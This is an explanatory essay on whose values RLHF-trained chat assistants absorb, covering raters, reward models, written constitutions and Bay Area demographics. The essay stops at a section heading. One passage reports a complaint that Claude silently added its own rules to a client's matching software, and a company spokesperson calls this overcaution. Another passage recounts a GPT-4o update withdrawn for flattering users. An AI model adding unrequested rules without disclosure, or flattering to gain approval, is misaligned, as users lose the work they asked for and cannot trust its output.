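# Whose Values RLHF-Trained Assistants Encode: Raters, Bay Area Technologists and the American Public

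## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and where do values enter it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly. Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use it after a much larger first stage of training, in which the model only learns to predict text. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values. Many of the comparisons depend on what is kind, fair or proper as well as what is correct, so somebody's values end up in the assistant. Critics say these values belong to a narrow group: the founders, executives and staff of technology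 firms around San Francisco (Bay Area technologists, for short), or people who think like them.

### The complaint and its variants

US vice president JD Vance said in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026 that the creators of virtually every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics", according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He named one possible exception, Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the chatbot Grok. Vance said that without accountability to the American people, these developers will build their worldview into every search and every response.

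Developers could hold all of these views and still sell an assistant that shows no trace of them, so the charge holds only if their views influence the assistant's answers. That influence need not be deliberate. Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI scholars saw no proof that anyone had intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative views, although some studies had found left-of-centre answers to certain policy questions. Vance's opponents point to his exception. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, calls Musk "the one guy who's been caught doing it", and a letter from the Office of Senator Markey cites Grok's statement, in May 2025, that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. That statement is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no records of its training to consult and may be repeating what people have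 written about it.

Some of the same worry comes from inside the industry. Six days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a company's employees affect the bias of its system, and Altman answered "100%". According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he said that OpenAI tries to avoid "the SF groupthink bubble", does better at this than any other San Francisco company he knows of, and is probably still deep in it. But he was most nervous about the bias of "the human feedback raters", the people who compare the answers. He said that OpenAI understood selecting them less well than any other part of the process, and had not yet built a way to verify that it was getting a representative sample. He also said that talk of aligning AI with human values has a "hidden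 asterisk", because the speaker tends to mean the values that the speaker approves of. These remarks are not measurements, and they describe OpenAI in 2023, but they show that the head of the leading developer thought the problem was real and unsolved.

A month later, a post by one of the statistician Andrew Gelman's co-bloggers on his blog went further. *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* argues that OpenAI, whether by open decision or by default, gave ChatGPT the outlook of a West Coast liberal. OpenAI wanted its models to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but people disagree about what those words require, so someone had to choose an interpretation. Had OpenAI chosen the far right of the American mainstream, the post argues, a different part of the population would be complaining. The post makes a good argument that developers cannot avoid choosing, but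 it gives much less evidence for which viewpoint they chose. One reader asked how the author had identified the ideology, since ChatGPT had declined to take a side when the reader gave it the first question of a well-known political quiz. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT told a joke about a man but refused to tell one about a woman, which is suggestive but is only one pair of chats.

Another complaint, which has little to do with American parties, is that assistants reflect the outlook of rich Western countries in general. On this view, a Republican and a Democrat in Ohio may both take for granted things in an assistant's answer that a reader in Lagos or Jakarta finds foreign. Even the post on Gelman's blog partly supports this view, since it describes its West Coast liberal as on the far left of the American mainstream but relatively conservative by European standards. The two complaints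 call for different remedies, because hiring more raters in Alabama would partly address Vance's objection but do nothing for the reader in Jakarta.

### From text predictor to assistant

Suppose a parent types: "My sixteen-year-old says she's done with church. Should I make her come with us?"

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, will continue this the way similar passages tend to continue. It might produce a pastor's reply, a furious comment from someone whose own parents made them go, or three more questions of the same kind, as on a forum page. Altman described the training text as a mixture of open-source databases, material that OpenAI gets through partnerships, and things from the internet. He said the base model holds a lot of knowledge but is not easy to use. It has a range of possible continuations rather than a settled position on the parent's question, and the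 probability of each depends on who wrote the text and how often.

Post-training, which covers everything after the base model, usually begins with people writing example answers of the kind the developer wants. The model trains on these until it answers questions instead of rambling. At this stage, someone already has to decide how a good answer should respond. An example answer to the parent could open by asking why the girl wants to stop, or with the duty of parents to raise their children in the faith.

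Next, the model generates two answers, and a rater compares them and picks the better one. Suppose answer A advises the parent to let the girl decide, and answer B says that parents may fairly expect a child living at home to attend. Both are polite and well written. The rater's choice goes into the preference data. If several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for example by majority vote.

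Raters cannot judge every answer that an assistant will ever give, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. Training fits these numbers to the raters' choices by way of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A is one point ahead, and about 88% when A is two points ahead. Elo ratings in chess use a rescaled version of this formula. Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. If raters choose A in 73 of every 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about one point, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

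Reinforcement learning is the last step. The assistant-to-be generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what the raters saw, and a long enough search will turn up strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it stood after the example answers. Write π₀ for the starting model's probabilities and π for those of the model in training. The objective is then to maximise

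(expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two models part ways. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible π is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

This solution follows from rearranging the objective, which is the average of r − β log(π/π₀), into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution in the last formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so matching them maximizes the objective. Real training runs only approach this solution.

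The formula multiplies two sources of values together. Suppose the starting model gives the parent answer B 80% of the time and answer A 20% of the time, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β at 1, the share of A rises to about 40%, so the assistant still usually gives the parent answer, against the raters' preference. With β at 0.5, A reaches about 65%. With β at 0.1, A passes 99.9% and the starting model's leaning almost disappears, which matters a good deal when the raters were divided. An answer to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its score.

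Here, a smaller β lets the reward change behaviour more. Some technical papers instead define β as a multiplier on the reward, so a larger β means more change.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular relative of RLHF, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The result still depends on the raters' judgments, so almost everything Coyne argues about raters also applies to this method.

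### What a rater's choice contains

A value is a standard for judging what is good, right or important. In the parent's case, how much weight someone gives to a girl's freedom of conscience against her parents' authority is a value, and so is how much they think keeping the faith matters, if at all. Several things besides values can also lead a rater to prefer answer A, and both critics and defenders of AI companies tend not to distinguish them.

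A rater's choice can also reflect a factual belief, such as that teenagers whose parents force them to attend religious services are less likely to be religious as adults. That belief is either true or false, and a devout rater who holds it may pick response A because she wants teenagers to stay religious, which a secular rater does not care about. Raters may also prefer A's style because it was shorter or warmer, or did not use bullet points. A political opinion is different from both a factual belief and a style preference, because it is a position on a contested matter of law or public policy, such as whether public schools should release pupils for religious instruction. People usually reach such positions by combining values with factual beliefs, so two people with the same values can vote differently. An assistant's answers to a political survey, a common way of measuring its lean,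 are therefore only indirect evidence of its values.

Preference data don't show why a rater chose an answer. A rater who chose it for its brevity leaves the same record as one who chose it on principle. If the permissive answers in a batch also happen to be shorter, a reward model may learn to reward permissiveness when the raters only wanted fewer words. For this sort of reason, Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions, with a different design for each. Whether an answer is true and whether it is offensive are different kinds of question, and there is no reason to ask the same people both or to count their replies in the same way.

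### Four places where values enter

Values first enter through the pretraining text. The people who wrote most about teenagers and church have the most influence on which statements about them the base model treats as probable, and people who write on the internet are an unusual sample of humanity. A commenter on the Gelman's blog post describes the internet as a sample heavily biased by age, socio-economic status and country of residence, and adds that developers filter the text before training. Values that enter at this stage don't come from raters and, as the arithmetic above shows, can persist despite the raters' preferences if β is large.

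Values also enter through written rules. A developer's model rules (its published or internal account of how the assistant should behave) might require the assistant to stay neutral on religion, or to give weight to a minor's own wishes. Raters' instructions matter too. Raters who are asked "Which answer is better?" can use their own judgment, while those asked "Which answer best fits company policy?" are meant to set it aside. The wording of the rules matters even more when a developer uses AI feedback, in which a model applies written principles in place of human raters.

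The choice of raters depends largely on what the developer wants from them, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that technical papers often conflate. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature, as a representative sample of the public whose decision counts because of who they are.

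These roles bear on the complaints of Vance and Altman. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, a rater's personal views are noise, and good training removes them. The assistant then has, by design, the values of whoever wrote the rules, and a perfectly representative pool of raters would not change that. Altman's worry about an unrepresentative sample makes sense only if raters are speaking for a community or for the public. A company can also claim to give raters one role while building a system that gives them another. Coyne points out that checking raters against "gold-standard" answers written by the designers is a sign of the first role. A developer that recruits a broad sample of Americans and then drops those who fail such a check has therefore narrowed the sample again. Even checking whether raters agree with each other is inappropriate if the aim is to capture the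 views of a diverse public, whose members will disagree.

Altman said RLHF needs remarkably little data, far less than pretraining does. A modest number of people can therefore shift how an assistant talks to all its users.

The last step is merging the ratings. If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the developer can record either that A is better or that 60% preferred it. Coyne finds it reasonable to record only that A is better where disagreement is just error around a single right answer, but if the aim is to learn a community's standards, the 60% is the fact to record. Where raters fall into a majority and a minority with very different preferences, there is a case for weighting the groups before counting. Many pairs get only one rater, in which case the reward model does the merging implicitly by fitting one set of scores to different people's choices.

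Tracing a particular behaviour back to one of the four is much harder. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating platform called Keeper AI, complained that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" while working on the company's matching software. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports his complaint alongside a reply from Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Claude's maker, Anthropic. Arbus denied that Anthropic trains Claude to sabotage work, and said that some of the recent complaints looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. If Kozloski's description is accurate and Arbus's explanation fits it, Claude made a rule against sorting people by skin colour that nobody at Anthropic had written. The rule could have come from the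 pretraining text, Anthropic's written principles or its raters' choices, and the behaviour would look the same from outside in each case.

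## Who rates the answers, and who writes the rules for rating?

OpenAI has published more about the raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, than about any it has hired since. It later used the same training method for ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Among those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The percentages fit 18 answers, which would mean three Americans. Another seven respondents came from seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

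The crudest version of the complaint, that people in San Francisco pick the winning answers, is wrong about InstructGPT, or at least about the half of its raters who replied. It may fit OpenAI's earlier work slightly better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 of the labelers on a project that trained models to write summaries, and found that they were more likely to be White and American.

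### How OpenAI picked its raters and what it told them

Candidates for the InstructGPT job took a screening test. They flagged sensitive text, defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political content. They also ranked answers by quality and wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task, and looked for a score of at least 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. OpenAI wanted the team as a whole to cover many groups, but said it could not legally hire by demographic.

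How much such a test filters out people with different values depends on how many of its items are contested. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 90% of ordinary items and 30% of contested ones. If one item in ten is contested, she agrees 84% of the time overall and passes, but if half are contested, she agrees only 60% of the time and fails. About 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were sensitive, so her opinions would barely affect her score on a ranking test with similar prompts. She could well fail the flagging test, which OpenAI built around sensitive material.

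Some evidence suggests that the screening did not produce a group with unusual tastes. OpenAI hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and did not train on their ratings. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly. But most of the prompts asked for things like stories, summaries and brainstormed lists, and people who agree about which summary is clearer may still disagree about whether a teenager should have to go to church.

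Few of the reward model's training prompts asked for moral judgments or opinions. Among the prompts that labelers tagged, 1.1% asked for a moral judgment and 7.7% for opinionated content. If the first share held across all 33,207 prompts, about 365 asked for a moral judgment. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. The reward model may therefore have learned to score answers to moral questions from a few hundred prompts, each labeled by whichever contractor happened to get it, and from whatever carried over from less controversial material.

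The contractors were also told that outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and that in borderline cases they should consider which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. When they were unsure, they could ask the researchers in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the result: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The model's hedging may be an example. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. If they were right, the raters passed on a preference that someone at OpenAI had written down.

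OpenAI's customers also had a limited say, because most of the prompts came from people using an early version of the model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these users from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI developers disclose, Chalkidis (2025) takes the roughly 41,000 customer prompts to mean that customers also compared answers. That seems to be a misreading, since Ouyang and colleagues describe the rankings as the work of the contracted labelers.

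### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic chose its raters quite differently in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) used workers in the United States, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had tried the site's international workers but judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They then looked at the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied.

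Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers for agreement, and later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. They also mostly let the workers define "helpful" and "harmful", but they did instruct them in detail that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should not be rewarded for making things up. The researchers selected workers for good writing, which may have shaped the pool because it probably favours people with more schooling.

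The two companies' surveys show how different the groups were:

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT (19 respondents) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Only one of Anthropic's 115 general workers identified as Hispanic, although about one in five Americans does. A companion project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), recruited 324 American workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Of these workers, 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census figures that Anthropic used. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

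Neither OpenAI's table nor Anthropic's has a row for party, religion or home state. Vance's complaint is about secular and progressive views, so those facts would help test it, at least for the raters. One could guess from age and education, but the guess would be about 28 people who were good at writing to a chatbot and may have been unusual in other ways.

Google had a similar problem with age. In *LaMDA*, a paper on a Google chat model, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) found that too many of their raters were between 25 and 34 and conceded that the pool might not reflect the model's users.

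DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, gave its raters less room for their own views. For a chatbot called Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, after consulting earlier research on harmful language and, for the rules on legal, financial and medical advice, an in-house lawyer. A rater saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. Other tasks asked raters simply to choose the best reply. DeepMind trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule judgments, and when Sparrow had several possible replies it could rank them by a combined score:

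score = [exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(p̄))] × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, and qᵢ is the predicted probability that the reply obeys rule i. The first factor is 0.5 for a reply with an average preference score and about 0.73 for one that scores a point higher. The second factor is the nth root of the product of the rule probabilities, so breaking a single rule has a limited effect. If a reply is 99% certain to break one of 23 rules and certain to obey the rest, the factor only falls to about 0.82. If that reply's preference score is also a point above average, its total is about 0.60, which is higher than the 0.50 for an average reply that breaks no rules. With this formula, raters' preferences could therefore outweigh DeepMind's rules.

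A rule could also affect answers it was not meant to cover. One of the 23 rules barred Sparrow from claiming opinions or religious beliefs. When a user who had felt sad for weeks asked whether it might be depression, Sparrow said it was not a doctor and added, "I was trained not to have opinions on political, social, or religious issues."

Meta's instructions for its 2023 model reversed one of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness above truth and harmlessness during training, and switched the order only for the final evaluation. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), Meta asked the people who wrote its example answers to put harmlessness above being informative or helpful wherever a prompt might lead to a problematic response, and gave them a list of response types it considered bad for users. A contractor who moved from one project to the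 other would have had to treat the same awkward question differently, even if their own beliefs hadn't changed.

### Who does the work now

Developers have disclosed much less since. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found nothing further about how OpenAI hires, selects or trains its raters for GPT-4 and later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers who choose between outputs and test the model, but did not say where those workers live. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain data projects, but Chalkidis could not tell whether those projects include collecting preferences.

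*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) names Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples of intermediaries, and treats the trade as a contract problem in which the developer offers terms and the annotator then decides how much care to take. The developer cannot observe that care directly, so it has to infer it from the ratings, for instance by checking whether annotators agree. This is a reasonable way to catch someone who clicks at random, but an annotator who reads carefully and honestly disagrees can look much the same.

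Pay has varied widely. For its red-teaming project, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which it estimated came to at least California's minimum wage, and paid Upwork workers $20 an hour. DeepMind's policy was to pay workers at least their local living wage. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled abusive text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama took home less than $2 an hour, although their labels were for a filter, not a reward model. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train models, said in 2025 that it paid an average of over $85 an hour.

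That gap reflects a move towards specialists. In September 2025 Musk's xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would greatly expand its specialist team. As models got better, a random contractor could no longer tell which of two answers about contract law or organic chemistry was right. It's hard to say how this affects an assistant's values. A chemist who only rates chemistry has little chance to express a view about parents and church. But if developers now ask mostly credentialed people to rate everything, the pool will be even less like the public than the 2022 pools were.

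Ordinary users also supply some of the ratings. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and Chalkidis describes the sites' voting systems as the source of the preferences. Reddit's users therefore had a small part in training those models before any paid worker did. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on them to an update of GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering, and said the new reward had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users far outnumber any set of contractors, but those who press a button are self-selected and may do so because an answer pleased them.

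### Extension, evidence or authority

These pipelines differ in what they ask of raters as well as in whom they hire, and Coyne's three roles help describe the difference. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to new cases. The researchers said as much, and they selected candidates for agreeing with them. Anthropic's 2022 project is a case of evidence, because the researchers hoped to learn something new from varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd." Coyne also puts Sparrow under evidence, arguing that whether a reply gives financial advice is more or less objective. That seems debatable. The raters did supply evidence about whether Sparrow had broken DeepMind's rules, but they had no say in what the rules should be. Coyne allows for mixtures of this kind, in which the designers want raters to track some further standard.

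Coyne does not classify Llama 2, but it looks like extension, since Meta decided the priorities and supplied the examples. Llama 3's process also looks like extension. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes analysing the quality of the collected data and giving annotators "systematic, actionable feedback", which is how people are trained to meet someone else's standard.

None of these developers gave raters authority, the role in which a group makes decisions because of whom it represents. Coyne's clearest examples of this role are research proposals. In one, "jury learning", Gordon and colleagues model each annotator separately, so whoever runs the system has to say openly which groups should decide a case and in what proportions.

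Mixing roles that don't fit together causes problems for a developer. Coyne calls one form of this self-defeat, and standard advice contains an example. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, explains that a harmless and helpful chatbot needs labelers with varied backgrounds. It then describes the usual screening, which undoes some of that variety by keeping only labelers who agree closely with experts. Screening for agreement makes sense if the experts know the answer, as with a drug dose, but a question like the parent's may have no expert.

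Vague instructions also let raters apply different standards. OpenAI told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, the community's standards or their own. If raters interpret it differently, the reward model will fit a blend of their interpretations, and nobody can say afterwards whose standard it is.

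The most important failure for the dispute over values is misattribution, in which a company publicly describes one role for raters but gives them another. This lets the developer shift responsibility onto raters who had no real freedom. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by saying they had aligned their model to a specific group, not to "human values" at large. Anthropic has been less careful with the phrase. Chalkidis found that Anthropic used it in the documents for both Claude 3 and Claude 3.7 to describe training the model to follow principles that Anthropic itself had chosen.

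Coyne would assign the roles question by question. Designers may decide the assistant's tone, since it is their product. People with relevant knowledge should judge facts, and a sample of the community should say what counts as offensive. A representative group should have binding input on whether the assistant takes a stance on a political controversy. This is roughly the opposite of what the documented pipelines do, and it would be slow and expensive. Someone would also have to decide which questions count as political, and that person would have a good deal of power.

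### From written rules to training signal

A developer can also rely less on raters by writing down its rules and having a model apply them. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Training on the rewrites produces a new model, which then generates pairs of answers. A second model reads each pair together with a principle, and its probability of choosing the first answer becomes the label, replacing the share of raters who preferred that answer. In the original version, AI judged harmlessness, but people still rated helpfulness.

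Anthropic presented this as a gain in openness. Chalkidis notes that the Claude 2 documentation contrasted the constitution's explicit values with the values that human feedback determines implicitly. A written list of principles is easier to inspect than the opinions of 28 workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which are hard to infer from their ratings.

But principles need interpreting. Anthropic's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose provisions can conflict in the case of the sixteen-year-old who is done with church. The declaration guarantees freedom of conscience and religion, but it also gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education. A model asked which answer better respects the declaration has to weigh these rights against each other, and the text gives no method for doing so. Coyne argues that the model fills such gaps from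 its pretraining text, so AI feedback combines the judgment of whoever chose the principles with moral intuitions from that text. Replacing the raters therefore gives more influence to the people who write the rules and to text from the internet.

Company staff write the rules. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, with substantial parts by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher at the company. Under it, Claude should handle contested political subjects much as a judge or civil servant would. It should give balanced information in neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, but it should not pretend that the evidence is evenly split when it isn't. The constitution commits to no single ethical theory, and Claude should treat ethical questions with the same rigour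 and humility as open scientific ones. Anthropic has said that Claude models use the document to generate training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

OpenAI's staff write its counterpart, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how they reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the February 2025 version, assistants should give the relevant context on most moral questions, including different cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. But they should plainly call grave violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, wrong. For models that reason before they answer, OpenAI has used a technique called deliberative alignment. The model produces reasoning when given the relevant policy, and OpenAI then trains it on good examples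 with the policy removed, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Chalkidis groups this with AI feedback because no person has to write the reasoning.

On politics, Google similarly wants its Gemini models to give neutral answers based on "authoritative, consensus facts", or several perspectives where there is no consensus.

All of these policies aim at neutrality, which at least partly answers Vance, since none of them directs an assistant to be progressive. But someone has to decide which questions are open. An assistant told to be balanced on contested questions and plain about settled ones will answer quite differently depending on which questions count as contested, and people with different politics classify gender identity, say, or the causes of crime differently. The staff who make that decision work for companies based in or near San Francisco, so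 their politics affect the result even if every rater lives in Manila. OpenAI acknowledged a similar influence when it released GPT-4, saying that its way of finding outside researchers to test the model probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

AI feedback has also spread well beyond the companies that write constitutions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, gave language models almost the same guideline as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples, and had them label more. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each had already been through its developer's post-training. Any leanings these models had picked up from Anthropic's or Alibaba's raters and rules could therefore pass into the new reward model and into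 any assistant trained with it. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a survey of the human annotators would not reveal it.

### An audit of three datasets

Researchers can also look for values in the data raters produced, rather than asking who the raters were. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) did this for three public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons; OpenAI's comparisons for WebGPT, a model that searches the web; and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, a set of answers written by GPT-4. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on human values, kept 120, and sorted the values into seven groups. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's data by hand, giving each its single dominant value. They agreed well on a trial batch of 200, scoring 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is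 the agreement expected by chance.

The hand labels came out as follows:

| Dominant value | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

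Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier that was about 80% accurate, then ran it on all three datasets. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in each, making up 78% of the WebGPT data and 67% of the Alpaca data. Justice and rights was the least common in each, at 1.8% for Anthropic and well under 1% for the other two. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on so few examples will reason poorly about justice, especially in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. They also found some ugly answers among those raters had preferred. In one, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggested redefining the word.

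The result mostly describes what people talk to chatbots about. A question about how to buy a slave counts under justice, and one about where to get a flu jab counts under information seeking, whichever answer the rater preferred. A rater's values would show up in the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, because a reward model learns only from that difference. In Anthropic's data, the two sets are almost identical by this measure. Wisdom and knowledge make up 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights make up 1.76% of both.

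This doesn't show that Anthropic's raters had no preference between values, because the classifier could easily have missed one. It read only the first 128 tokens of each item, roughly 100 words. In Anthropic's data, the chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are the same up to the assistant's last reply, so in longer conversations the classifier would not have reached the part that differed. The other two datasets, as the audit used them, contained no preferences to examine. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues took the first answer in each pair whether or not raters had preferred it, and for Alpaca, GPT-4 wrote the answers and no rater chose between them.

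The paper lists further limits. Many items express several values, but the labeller has to pick one. The journals and conversations are mainly Western, and a different list of values would give different results. A scheme with groups for piety, loyalty or respect for parents might have sorted some conversations differently. Those are the values on which a secular progressive and a churchgoing conservative would be most likely to disagree.

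## How do Bay Area technologists' values differ from other Americans'?

People who complain about San Francisco values may mean those of the region's residents, technology workers, the founders and executives of technology firms, or the staff of AI laboratories. A nurse in Oakland lives in the Bay Area but has no say in how Claude answers a question about church. A software founder in Austin may share many of those values without having lived in California. The available evidence also differs by group. Pollsters have asked residents about religion, and in 2017 three researchers surveyed founders and chief executives about politics. For laboratory staff, the main evidence is records of political donations.

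### The region's residents

Bay Area residents are more Democratic, less Christian and better educated than other Americans, and more than twice as likely to come from abroad:

| | San Francisco metro area | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 presidential vote | Harris +52.0 | Trump +1.5 |
| Christian | 46% | 62% |
| No religious affiliation | 42% | 29% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 52.7% | 35.6% |
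| Median age | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Born abroad | 31.9% | 14.1% |

The figures for the region's vote, education, age and birthplace come from Akashic Edge, a site that compiles public statistics. The religious figures come from the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study, as reported in Axios' *Religion isn't important to most Bay Area residents, Pew study finds* (2025) for the Bay Area and Pew's *Religious identity* (2025) for the country.

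Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 451 adults in the San Francisco area, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. That sample is too small to show whether Christians outnumber the religiously unaffiliated there, but large enough to show that the area is less religious than the country. In the area, 54% of adults said religion was not too important or not at all important in their lives. Politics seems to matter more than place, though, since only 37% of self-described liberals nationwide call themselves Christian, a lower share than among all adults in the San Francisco area.

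The metro area leaves out Santa Clara County, where Google and Nvidia are headquartered. Akashic Edge's *California 2024 Presidential Election* puts Harris's margin there at 39.9 points, compared with 64.8 in San Francisco. Harris won both counties easily, but the 25-point difference is about as large as the gap between a safe Democratic state and a swing state.

The region has also moved a little towards the Republicans. ABC7 News' *Data shows higher percentage of CA, Bay Area residents voting for Trump* (2024) reported, before all ballots were counted, that Trump's share had risen since 2020 in all nine Bay Area counties. In San Francisco, the Democratic margin fell from 72.5 points to 64.8. But City Stats' *San Francisco County, CA* shows that Trump gained only about 6,000 votes there while the Democrats lost about 54,000, so most of the change came from people who moved away, stayed at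 home or chose someone else.

Some stereotypes about the region are wrong or apply only to its technology workers. Its median resident is slightly older than the median American, and USAFacts puts the share of residents under 18 at 18.7%, compared with 21.6% nationally. The region is unusually well educated even for a metro area. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) found that 37.8% of adults in American metro areas had a bachelor's degree in 2020–2024.

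None of this distinguishes San Francisco from other big liberal cities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the residents of Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco as agreeing on most policy issues. Technologists often disagree with their neighbours, so finding out what they think requires asking them directly. Koehn's *Tech Has Bought Itself a More Moderate San Francisco* describes the technology elite helping to pay for a wave of moderate politicians in the city, after years of anger at how it was run.

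### What founders and chief executives believed in 2017

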